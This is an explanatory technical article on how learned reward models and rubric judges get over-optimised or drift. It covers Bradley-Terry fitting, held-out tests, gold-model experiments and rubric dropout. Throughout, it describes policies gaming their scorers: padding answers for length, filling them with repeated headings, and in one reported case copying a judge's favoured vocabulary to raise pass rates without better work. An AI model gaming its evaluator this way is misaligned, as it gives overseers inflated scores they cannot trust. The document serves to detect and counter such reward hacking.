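# Detecting over-optimisation and drift in learned scoring models with held-out and segmented tests

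## Learned scoring models and the ways their scores go wrong

A scoring model is a learned model that reads an output, usually text written by another model, and returns a number or verdict meant to represent its quality. Developers of language models use scoring models because human judgement is slow and expensive, and training and testing need far more judgements than people can supply. The model that produces the scored outputs is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions. Engineers may train the policy to score well or just select its highest-scoring outputs.

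A scoring model used to train a policy can go wrong after it has passed its first tests. Training the policy to score well can push it towards outputs that the scoring model overrates. Conditions can also change, such as when customers ask different things, the standard for a good answer shifts, or somebody replaces the scorer. Evaluators look for both problems using labelled cases kept out of training, second scorers that no policy has trained against, and test sets split into segments.

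In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) divide scoring models into discriminative ones, which map a question and an answer directly to a number, and generative ones, which write a critique and use it to reach a verdict. They call both "reward models". For studying over-optimisation, it is better to reserve the term for scoring models that engineers train on preference comparisons and then use as the target for training another model or selecting its outputs.

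### From compared pairs to a score

A hypothetical software company uses a language model to draft e-mail replies to its customers' questions. To train a second model to score replies by quality, the company shows its support staff two drafts for the same question and asks which is better. After some months it has 10,000 judgements.

Turning judgements into scores takes a statistical assumption, and the usual one is the model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has an unobserved strength, and the chance that a judge picks answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between the two strengths. If $r(x,A)$ is the score of answer A to question $x$, then

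$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a difference of zero into a probability of one half and a large positive difference into a probability close to one. In *Lecture 2* of his course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert describes the formula as a useful approximation rather than a law of nature.

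To build the scorer, engineers start from a language model, fit it with a final layer that outputs a single number, and adjust it so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. For a pair in which the staff chose $y_w$ and rejected $y_l$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose a customer asks how to reset a password. Answer A gives the right link in two sentences. Answer B spends four paragraphs on account security and puts the link at the bottom. The staff chose A. Partway through training, the scorer gives A 1.4 and B 0.6. The difference of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of 0.69 that A wins, so the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the staff had chosen B, the loss would have been −log 0.31, or 1.17. Each training step raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's, in proportion to the probability the scorer gave the rejected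 answer (0.31 if A won, 0.69 if B won). The scorer therefore changes most when it gave the rejected answer a high probability.

Adding 100 points to both scores would not change this calculation. The zero point of a reward model is therefore arbitrary, and its makers have to set it by hand. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the work behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) shifted their reward model's scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had done the same in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, using the human-written summaries in a collection of Reddit posts.

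Comparisons determine a set of scores, up to that one shared constant, only if a chain of comparisons connects all the items. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) includes this condition in its definition of identifiability. Support staff never compare an answer about invoices with an answer about routers, so no chain connects the two groups. A neural network will apply some of what it learns from one kind of question to the other, but *ResponseRank* (2025) cautiously concludes that scores are comparable only where similar training comparisons link the items. An average score of 2.1 on invoice questions and 1.3 on router questions therefore does not show that the company answers invoice questions better.

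### Selection, training and judging

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n: draw n outputs from the policy for the same question and keep the one that scores highest. The policy's parameters stay as they were, yet the distribution of answers that reach customers changes. Researchers express the size of such a change as a KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point. With $\pi_0$ for the starting policy and $\pi$ for the optimised one, it is the average, over outputs $y$ drawn from $\pi$, of

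$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as $\pi$ gives weight to outputs that $\pi_0$ seldom produced. For best-of-n, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate it as log n − (n−1)/n, which is 0.64 for four drafts and 1.84 for sixteen. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, more carefully gives the same expression as an upper bound.

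Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (often PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues did not hand the raw score to the algorithm. They used

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

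The second term is a penalty whose average is β times the KL divergence. With β at 0.1, an answer that is twenty times as likely under the trained policy as under the starting policy loses 0.3 points. Stiennon and colleagues use the term to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues adopted it expressly to limit over-optimisation.

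A general-purpose language model can also serve as a scoring model, known as a judge. An evaluator prompts it with instructions or a rubric and asks for a grade, or for the better of two answers, often to compare versions of a product or monitor one in use. According to Lambert, judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests of reward models, though they are cheaper to set up. Liu and colleagues report that in some reasoning tasks generative scorers usually beat discriminative ones built on the same base model. Both findings may hold, since they cover different tasks and comparisons. Like any reward model, a judge becomes an optimisation target once someone repeatedly revises a system to raise the judge's scores.

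The proxy score comes from the model that the policy is optimising against. The gold score comes from whatever a given study treats as the truth, which may be people, an exact checker such as a set of program tests, or a separate, stronger model. Wahi warns that a gold score is an approximation too, and asks researchers to state what their independent evaluation measures.

### Accuracy on unseen pairs

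The help-desk company sets aside 1,000 of its 10,000 comparisons before it trains its scorer. These are a held-out sample: labelled cases that nobody uses to train the scorer or the policy, or to choose between versions of either. Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the scorer gives the higher score to the answer that the staff chose. If it does so in 720 of the 1,000 pairs, its accuracy is 72%, compared with an expected 50% from random guessing.

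The practical ceiling on accuracy is well below 100%, because people disagree. Labellers whose judgements trained the InstructGPT reward models agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether reward models generalised to other people's preferences by dividing their labellers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out group and 72.4% on the labellers whose judgements were used in training. Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model only on summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on summaries of news articles. It agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, while the labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. An accuracy near 70% can therefore mean that a scorer predicts one person's choice about as well as another person would.

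Pairwise accuracy does not depend on the arbitrary zero, so it allows comparison between scorers whose raw scores have different zeros or scales. It also does not reflect margins, so a pair ranked correctly by 0.01 counts as much as one ranked correctly by 3 points, and a large error counts the same as a narrow one. The log loss given above takes margins into account, so developers usually monitor both.

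### A scorer that favours length

When two drafts look plausible and neither has an obvious mistake, many busy support staff pick the longer one. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses how such habits affect a Bradley-Terry fit. Some habits produce inconsistent rankings, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no set of scores can reproduce exactly. But scores can perfectly represent a steady preference for a familiar format or a certain length, so the fitted reward includes that preference as if it were quality.

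Suppose the help-desk scorer gives each answer its true quality plus half a point for every hundred words. A precise reply of 60 words with a quality of 2.0 scores 2.3. A rambling reply of 300 words with a quality of 1.2 scores 2.7. The worse answer scores higher because its extra length adds 1.2 points, which outweighs the 0.8-point difference in quality. The scorer still ranks answers of similar length accurately.

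Researchers have measured this bias towards length in real scoring models. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback in three settings and traced most of the gain in reward to longer outputs. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over the starting models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reported rank correlations of about 0.37 and 0.27 between length and score for two eight-billion-parameter reward models on RewardBench 2, a public test set.

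A correlation between length and score is weak evidence of a fault. A customer who asks for full instructions is right to prefer the longer reply, and *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges in its limitations that many people do want detail. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a comparison in which two methods of removing the score's dependence on length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on questions where annotators favoured the longer answer.

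Better evidence comes from a test in which the better text is the shorter one. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve summaries by small edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. Each edited summary is an altered item, a test case changed in a known way so that the evaluator knows the correct verdict in advance. Over all the edits, their larger reward model preferred the improved version 82.8% of the time, and a separate set of people did so 84.1% of the time. On edits that improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model chose the better version only 62.6% of the time, and people 76.4%. The overall figure barely showed this weakness. The shortening edits form a segment, which is a defined part of a test set, such as one subject, language, output source or score range, that the evaluator reports on separately.

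### Overfitting, over-optimisation and drift

Overfitting happens when a scorer memorises its training cases. Accuracy on those cases keeps rising while accuracy on the held-out sample falls. The help-desk scorer might reach 74% on training pairs and 72% on held-out pairs after one pass through the data, then 93% and 66% after five, because it has memorised particular tickets. Ouyang and colleagues found overfitting within a single pass. Their labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, giving 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. When all the comparisons were shuffled into one pool, the same answer appeared repeatedly in separate updates. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together.

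The company would not notice the scorer's preference for length from its held-out accuracy, however. The held-out comparisons come from the same busy staff as the training comparisons, so a scorer that shares their preference predicts their choices better, which may well raise its held-out accuracy.

Training the company's drafting model against the scorer can lead to over-optimisation, where further optimisation raises the proxy score while true quality falls. Drafts grow from 80 words to 400 and their scores keep improving, but customers who wanted one link write back to ask where it is. The proxy score should hold up on fresh questions too, because, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 9*, an over-optimised policy has truly become better at the proxy, on validation data as well as training data, and it is the measure that has failed. In *Over Optimization*, from his textbook, Lambert similarly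 distinguishes overfitting, where results on one measure differ between two portions of data, from over-optimisation, where two measures diverge. Both texts trace the idea to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target.

The company's original held-out sample does not help here either. The scorer and the 1,000 pairs have not changed, so accuracy is 72% both before and after the training run. To detect the fault, the company needs to have the new answers judged. It can do this with an audit, which means obtaining a trusted correctness label for an output that the scoring model has already scored. For example, a senior support engineer might reread fifty of the highest-scoring replies. The company can also use a held-out scorer, a second scoring model that engineers train on separate data and never let the policy optimise against. If the held-out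 scorer's scores stall while the proxy score climbs, the policy has probably found a quirk of the first scorer. However, the second scorer will miss the length problem if the same busy staff supplied its training data.

Drift is a loss of accuracy over time caused by changes in a scoring model's inputs, the standard of judgement or the scorer itself. It can happen without any optimisation, so it could occur even if the help desk left its drafting model unchanged for a year.

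- Its customers buy more routers, and questions about networks go from a tenth of the post to half. If the scorer is right on 54% of pairs about networks and 74% of pairs about everything else, overall accuracy falls from 72% to 64% although the scorer is no worse on either kind of question. This is covariate shift: the mix of inputs changes while the correct verdict on each input stays the same.
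- The company closes its old password page and moves resets into a phone app. Answer A, with its two sentences and its link, was right in January and is wrong in June. This is concept shift, in which the correct verdict on the same input changes.
- The supplier of a language model that the company uses as a judge updates it under an unchanged name, or a manager rewrites the rubric. Questions, answers and standard are the same as before, and the verdicts differ.

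Each change affects the scorer that favours long answers differently. Its bias does less harm among router questions than it did among billing ones, because a network fault may take twenty steps to describe. After the move to the app, a long answer based on the old page still gains half a point per hundred words, even though its instructions no longer work. An updated judge may no longer favour length, or may favour it more strongly.

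A frozen sample of old pairs can detect only some of these changes. Running it through the updated judge will reveal a change in the scorer. But the result will stay at the usual 72% after the mix of questions changes, because the sample still has the old mix, and after the move to the app, because its labels are still based on what suited the old page. Liu and colleagues find that many real reward models, especially discriminative ones, lose accuracy when the subject or difficulty of the questions changes, or even when only the format of the reasoning does.

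### The signal and the signed gap

Wahi gives over-optimisation a formal signature. Let $\hat J(\pi)$ be the average proxy score of a policy's outputs, known as its proxy return, and $J(\pi)$ the average of their true quality, its true return. If $\pi_t$ is the policy at step t of optimisation, the characteristic event is

$$\hat J(\pi_{t+1}) > \hat J(\pi_t) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi_{t+1}) < J(\pi_t)$$

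The proxy return rises between two steps while the true return falls. Wahi adds that a scorer can also be exploited in ways that don't fit this pattern. He reports that in one production system, a prompt change led the system to copy the judge's favoured vocabulary in its rationales. The rate at which the judge passed them rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in finding defects did not change, so the score had stopped reflecting quality even though quality had not fallen.

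The signed proxy gap, $g(\pi) = \hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)$, is positive when the scorer overrates the policy on average. The help-desk figures below assume the rule of half a point per hundred words and audits that measure true quality on the scorer's scale.

| Point in training | Mean length (words) | Proxy return | True return | Gap | Gap less starting gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
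| Checkpoint 1 | 140 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 260 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 420 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

Up to the first checkpoint, the extra words add useful steps and customers benefit. The signal of over-optimisation appears next, when the proxy return rises from 2.0 to 2.5 while the true return falls from 1.3 to 1.2. By the last checkpoint, the answers are worse than the untrained policy's, but the scorer rates them twice as high. Experiments with real reward models have produced curves of this general shape. Stiennon and colleagues found that a reward model's predictions became anti-correlated with human preferences under heavy optimisation.

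The gap had already widened between the start and the first checkpoint, while quality was improving, so a growing gap does not prove over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues show why with a simple case in which the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Choosing outputs with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for noise. If the two have equal variance, an output that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point better than average, so the gap grows with the score even though expected quality never declines.

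The size of the gap also depends on the scale and zero point of the proxy scores, which are conventions. Doubling every proxy score leaves the ranking of answers unchanged but raises the gap at checkpoint 3 from 2.1 to 5.0. Adding 3 to every proxy score raises each gap in the table by 3. Bradley-Terry training leaves the zero of a reward model undetermined, so the starting gap of 0.4 could as easily have been 3.4 or −2.6. Wahi makes the same point with a proxy that equals the true score plus a constant. Its scores are all wrong by that constant, but best-of-n selection against it does no systematic harm.

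Subtracting the starting gap, $g(\pi) - g(\pi_0)$, removes the constant and leaves what optimisation has added. If the questions are the same, it also removes any separate offset that the scorer attaches to each question, since the offset enters both averages equally. It does not correct for differences in units, so Gao and colleagues made two kinds of adjustment before comparing scores. They shifted every reward model so that the initial policy averaged zero, which is equivalent to subtracting the starting gap. They also adjusted the scales, setting the variance of the gold scores to one and rescaling the proxy scores to fit the gold model's preference probabilities on a validation set. When the gold score is, for example, the share of replies that a senior engineer accepts, the subtraction is meaningless until one scale is converted into the other. Wahi advises reporting the proxy return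 and the true return separately, whatever one does with the gap. This is sound advice, because detecting over-optimisation requires only the direction in which each of them moves.

### Optimisation also shifts the inputs

Over-optimisation and drift overlap more than their definitions suggest, because training a policy changes the text that the scorer is given. Very few of the help desk's 10,000 comparisons involved replies of more than 300 words, because the starting policy rarely wrote them. By the third checkpoint most replies are that long, and the scorer has almost no labels for text of this kind. Optimisation has shifted the scorer's inputs, as happens in drift.

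Stiennon and colleagues found that even a fixed metric can become less accurate as the policy changes. ROUGE, which scores a summary by its overlap in wording with a reference summary, agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on pairs from their supervised models, but about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on pairs from the policy trained on human feedback. Their reward models still agreed with labellers on 62% of the latter pairs. One response is to keep collecting labels as the policy changes. Ouyang and colleagues describe gathering new comparisons on the current best policy, then training a new reward model and a new policy, although in practice most of their comparisons came from the supervised policies. Another response is to correct the accuracy estimate statistically for the shift.

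The KL penalty rests on the idea that a policy which stays near its starting point cannot stray far into text the scorer has never seen. There is a theorem behind that hope. If the scorer's error on any single output lies within a range of width M, Wahi shows, then

$$|g(\pi) - g(\pi_0)| \le M \sqrt{\frac{D}{2}}$$

where D is the KL divergence from the starting policy. With a range of 2 points and a divergence of 0.02, optimisation can add at most 0.2 to the gap. The divergence of 0.64 that goes with best-of-four allows an addition of 1.13, which is little comfort on a scale where whole answers differ by a point.

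Selecting outputs by score can do harm even when the text is familiar. Wahi gives a toy example with five possible outputs, in which the starting policy produces a worthless one half the time and the scorer rates it 0.90 out of 1, higher than any other. Average true quality is 0.31 at the start. With the probabilities he gives, drawing just two outputs and keeping the higher-scoring one lowers it to 0.18. Quality falls because the scorer overrates the most common output, so selection makes that output even more common. A help desk whose original drafts were already padded would have much the same problem.

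When audits of recent replies show the scorer's accuracy falling, the cause could be the training run or a change in customers' questions. The company can test this by having the old policy answer this month's questions and auditing those replies too. If the scorer's accuracy holds up on them, the new policy's outputs are probably the cause. If it has dropped there as well, something changed that the training run did not cause.

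## Measuring over-optimisation against a stand-in for the truth

To observe over-optimisation, an evaluator needs to measure the policy's true return at many points during optimisation. A curve with twenty points and 1,000 questions at each requires 20,000 trusted judgements, and comparing scorers of different sizes requires a new curve for each scorer. Collecting that many human labels was too expensive for Gao and colleagues, so in 2022 they replaced the labellers with a large reward model, the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. This let them measure return as often as they liked, and later studies have used the same design.

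### The 2022 experiment

The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained for InstructGPT. The starting policy generated 100,000 pairs of answers, each pair to the same instruction. The gold model scored both answers, and the higher-scoring one was always labelled as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and held out the other 10,000 to measure how well each proxy had learned. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning with PPO. The gold model scored the results but was not used in the optimisation.

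The gold model supplies both the training labels and the final scores, so any disagreement between it and a proxy is by construction the proxy's error. The labels also contain no noise, so the proxies' task is easier than that of a help-desk scorer trained on the verdicts of staff who often disagree.

Measuring best-of-n at many values of n would be ruinous if each value needed its own drafts. Gao and colleagues used an estimator that reuses a single pool. Draw N drafts for a question and sort them by proxy score, lowest first. In a random subset of n drafts, the draft in position i is the top scorer with probability

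$$\binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

and the expected gold score of best-of-n is the average of the gold scores weighted by these probabilities. Suppose four drafts, in order of proxy score, have gold scores of 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3. The estimator gives 0.50 for a single draft, 0.55 for best-of-two, 0.45 for best-of-three and 0.30 for best-of-four. The four drafts already contain a small case of over-optimisation, because the proxy's favourite is a poor answer.

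### Two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the average gold score R, set to zero for the starting policy, against d, the square root of the KL divergence. Two formulas fitted the results. For best-of-n,

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning,

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Gao and colleagues fit α and β separately for each method and each proxy. In the best-of-n formula, α is the gain per unit of distance at d = 0, and β sets how fast that gain shrinks. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they do not trust it near the origin. They tried a version without this defect, but it extrapolated worse.

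The peak of each curve lies where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which puts the peak at d = α/2β, with a height of α²/4β. (A plot caption in the paper labels α/2β as the maximum score, but on the fitted formula it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) Gold quality is back at its starting level at twice the peak distance. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d. The peak is therefore at

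$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

with a height of β times that distance, and the gold score returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, a KL divergence of 4. That corresponds to about 147 drafts, since KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

| Drafts (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
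| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

A help desk with this scorer would get most of the available benefit from sixteen drafts. With 60,000 drafts, it would do about as well as with four. The decline is slow because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of drafts. Under the formula, the gold score does not return to zero until about 24 million drafts.

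Reinforcement learning is not slowed in this way, and its peak is also harder to predict because it depends exponentially on the ratio α/β. With α = 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5, while the same change moves a best-of-n peak from d = 1 to d = 1.25. A small error in the fitted β can therefore make the predicted peak of a training run very inaccurate.

A curve with two free coefficients can fit many datasets after the fact, so a good fit alone is weak evidence for a formula. Gao and colleagues have better evidence for the best-of-n formula. They chose it when they had results only up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6, and it predicted the gold scores well when they then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10. The reinforcement-learning formula passed a weaker test, in which they fitted it to the early part of each run and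 extrapolated to the rest. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which rise roughly in line with d but not closely enough for a straight line to predict them.

The curves show averages over many questions, and a single question can behave quite differently. One instruction in the study was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. Among ten drafts, the answer that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among a hundred, it was a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. An evaluator who follows only a few questions through a training run could easily miss a decline in the average, or infer one that did not happen.

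### What moves the peak

Larger proxies allow more optimisation before the gold score starts to fall. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep α the same for all proxy sizes, with only β shrinking as the proxy grew. These trends make it possible to estimate the gold score's peak for a large proxy from experiments on small ones.

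More comparisons also helped, but below about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. New comparisons helped more than repeated passes over the same ones. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.684, against 0.686 for one pass, while a single pass over 8,000 gave 0.655 (guessing gives 0.693). *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) covered a wider range, training proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recording the best gold score that best-of-n reached with each. This peak score grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the peak about four-fifths as much as going from 600 to 6,000. A plain logarithm, on which every tenfold increase adds the same amount, fitted almost as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992), and on both curves each additional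 comparison adds less than the one before.

Policy size affected over-optimisation less than one might expect. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The researchers acknowledge that two sizes are weak evidence for a general rule.

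Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty, though commonly used, did not change the gold score at a given distance from a run's starting point. The penalty kept runs from moving as far, so its effect resembled stopping them early. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings, and they set the penalty to zero in their other runs.

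KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a team that finds a safe divergence for best-of-n cannot use the same number for a PPO run. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, though reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak gold score.

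The reinforcement-learning formula also gives an estimate of what fresh labels are worth. Suppose a team covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

The last term is the benefit of retraining. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2.7, one round yields 1.36 and two rounds yield about 2.3. Gao and colleagues offer this calculation without testing it, and it must fail for large k because the formula breaks down at short distances.

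The basic pattern has been replicated outside OpenAI. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the experiment from openly available models, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Under best-of-n, they had trouble seeing the decline until they flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement. Limited computing power held them to 12,500 drafts per question, which for 1,000 questions took about 700 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. A team that tests a few dozen drafts and finds no decline has learned little about what a long training run would do.

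As a remedy, Coste and colleagues also trained five proxies on the same data from different random starts. They then optimised against either the lowest of the five scores or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. Neither method over-optimised under best-of-n. Under PPO, both also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent over-optimisation, whereas a single proxy needed a penalty twenty times as large, which considerably reduced performance.

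### Why ordinary noise cannot bend the curve

When a proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting by it widens the gap without lowering quality. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, a name from a taxonomy that Manheim and Garrabrant published in 2018. If X is the gold score, Z the noise and $\hat X = X + Z$ the proxy score, the expected gold score of an output with proxy score $\hat x$ is

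$$E[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = E[X] + \big(\hat x - E[X] - E[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The fraction at the end is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from real quality. When the noise has three times the variance of quality, the share is a quarter, so an output that scores 2 points above average on the proxy has an expected true quality half a point above average. The formula holds because X and X + Z are jointly normal with covariance Var(X), which makes the expected value of X a linear function of the observed X + Z.

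More noise flattens that line but never makes it slope downwards, so the falling curves in the experiment must have another cause. Gao and colleagues mainly suspect what the taxonomy calls extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces outputs unlike the text the proxy was trained on. They think noise explains the difference between the slope of the proxy score and α, while extremal Goodhart explains most of β.

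The effect of optimising a proxy score depends on how its error is distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if the error is independent of quality and has light tails, so that huge errors are extremely rare, optimisation under a KL penalty can raise true quality without limit. If the error has heavy tails, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy scores while their true quality is about the same as the starting policy's.

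Independent noise can make the gold score fall, but only if it includes rare errors much larger than the ordinary differences in quality. Suppose, as an invented example, that quality is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that a glitch adds 10 points to the score of one draft in a thousand at random. Best-of-10 gains about 1.5 points of true quality, because a batch of 10 almost never contains a glitched draft, and best-of-100 gains about 2.3. Best-of-1,000 gains only about 1.4, because in most batches a glitched draft wins whatever its quality. If every glitch is the same size, quality recovers once batches are large enough to contain several glitched drafts, since the best of those wins. If glitch sizes have a heavy tail, the draft with the largest error usually wins even in these larger batches.

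### Rubric graders in 2026

Many developers now train against a judge that applies a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each prompt. The judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether training against this more explicit kind of proxy leads to over-optimisation in the same way. They trained Qwen3 policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, an algorithm that draws a group of answers to each prompt, here sixteen, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GPT-4o mini was the proxy judge. Every 20 steps, it and a stronger judge from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers to a separate set of prompts, with the stronger judge's grades serving as the gold score. The stronger judge cost about twenty times as much per word,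 so a developer might use it for periodic checks but not for every training answer.

The first run trained the 8-billion-parameter policy on medical prompts and tested it on the hard portion of HealthBench, which has 1,000 prompts with rubrics written by physicians. Proxy and gold scores rose together at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 points to 44. The reward on the training prompts averaged 98% late in the run, so the developer would not have been able to detect the decline from the training log.

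The medical decline is small, however. Gold averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, three points below its peak. That peak is the highest of some thirty noisy readings, so it is probably inflated by chance, and a modest fall from it would appear even if quality had stayed level. The decline in the second domain is much more convincing. After training on science prompts, the same policy's gold score on ResearchQA, a set of research questions, fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. By then every answer ran to the maximum length, and much of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists.

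To counter over-optimisation, Yang and colleagues remove a random part of each rubric at every training step, always keeping at least three criteria. They score all sixteen answers in a group with the same shortened rubric so that the scores are comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the score only in the steps that include that criterion. Tests always use the full rubric.

The effect on the training signal can be written down. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion k and $\delta_k$ the amount by which an answer beats its group's average on it. If each criterion drops out independently with probability f, the answer's expected lead over its group shrinks by the same factor for every answer, which GRPO's rescaling cancels. What remains is added noise with a variance of

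$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2 \delta_k^2$$

At f = 0.5, a 4-point lead on one criterion has a variance of 4, while a 1-point lead on each of four criteria has a total variance of 1. This makes narrow advantages less reliable than broad ones, which stay fairly steady. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition that motivated the method and do not claim to have shown that it explains the results.

| Policy and domain | Gold peak, full rubric | Late gold, full rubric | Late gold, 30% dropped | Late gold, 50% dropped |
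|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

"Late gold" is the average over steps 400 to 600, in per cent. Dropout barely changed the peaks and mainly slowed the decline after them. On science, the largest policy still lost 16.4 points from its peak with half the rubric dropped, compared with 21.5 without dropout. On the medical prompts, dropping 60% of the rubric did slightly worse than dropping nothing, perhaps because the rest of the rubric no longer covered what makes an answer good.

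Nearly every figure in the table comes from a single training run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with half the rubric dropped, which Yang and colleagues trained twice. Late gold was 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other. That difference is as large as the benefit the table shows for that policy, and the second run did no better than training with the full rubric. The medical gains could therefore be chance. The science gains are larger and appear at all three model sizes, so they deserve more confidence.

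A refinement is to drop near-duplicate criteria together, as a block. If two criteria reward the same trick and each is dropped independently with a 50% chance, both are dropped only a quarter of the time, and at least one still rewards the trick the rest of the time. Dropping them as a block removes the reward half the time. Block dropout beat independent dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six reported comparisons. However, the 2.8-point lead comes from the later run of each method on the 4-billion-parameter medical policy. In the earlier pair of runs, independent dropout was ahead by 1.1 points.

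### When the gold model shares the proxy's errors

A gold model is itself a learned scorer that may have been trained on similar text or labels, and it may have the same weaknesses as the proxy. The proxy score can be written as true quality plus a shared error S plus an error of its own, and the gold score as true quality plus S plus a different error. S cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so the gap between them does not reflect the shared error, however large it becomes.

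A gold model that shares the scorer's bias can hide a fall in true quality. In the help-desk training run, true quality rose from 1.0 to 1.3 and then fell to 0.8. A gold model with half the scorer's length bias would have given scores of 1.2, 1.65, 1.85 and 1.85 at the four points. These scores level off but never fall, so the company would have concluded that training longer was at worst a waste of money.

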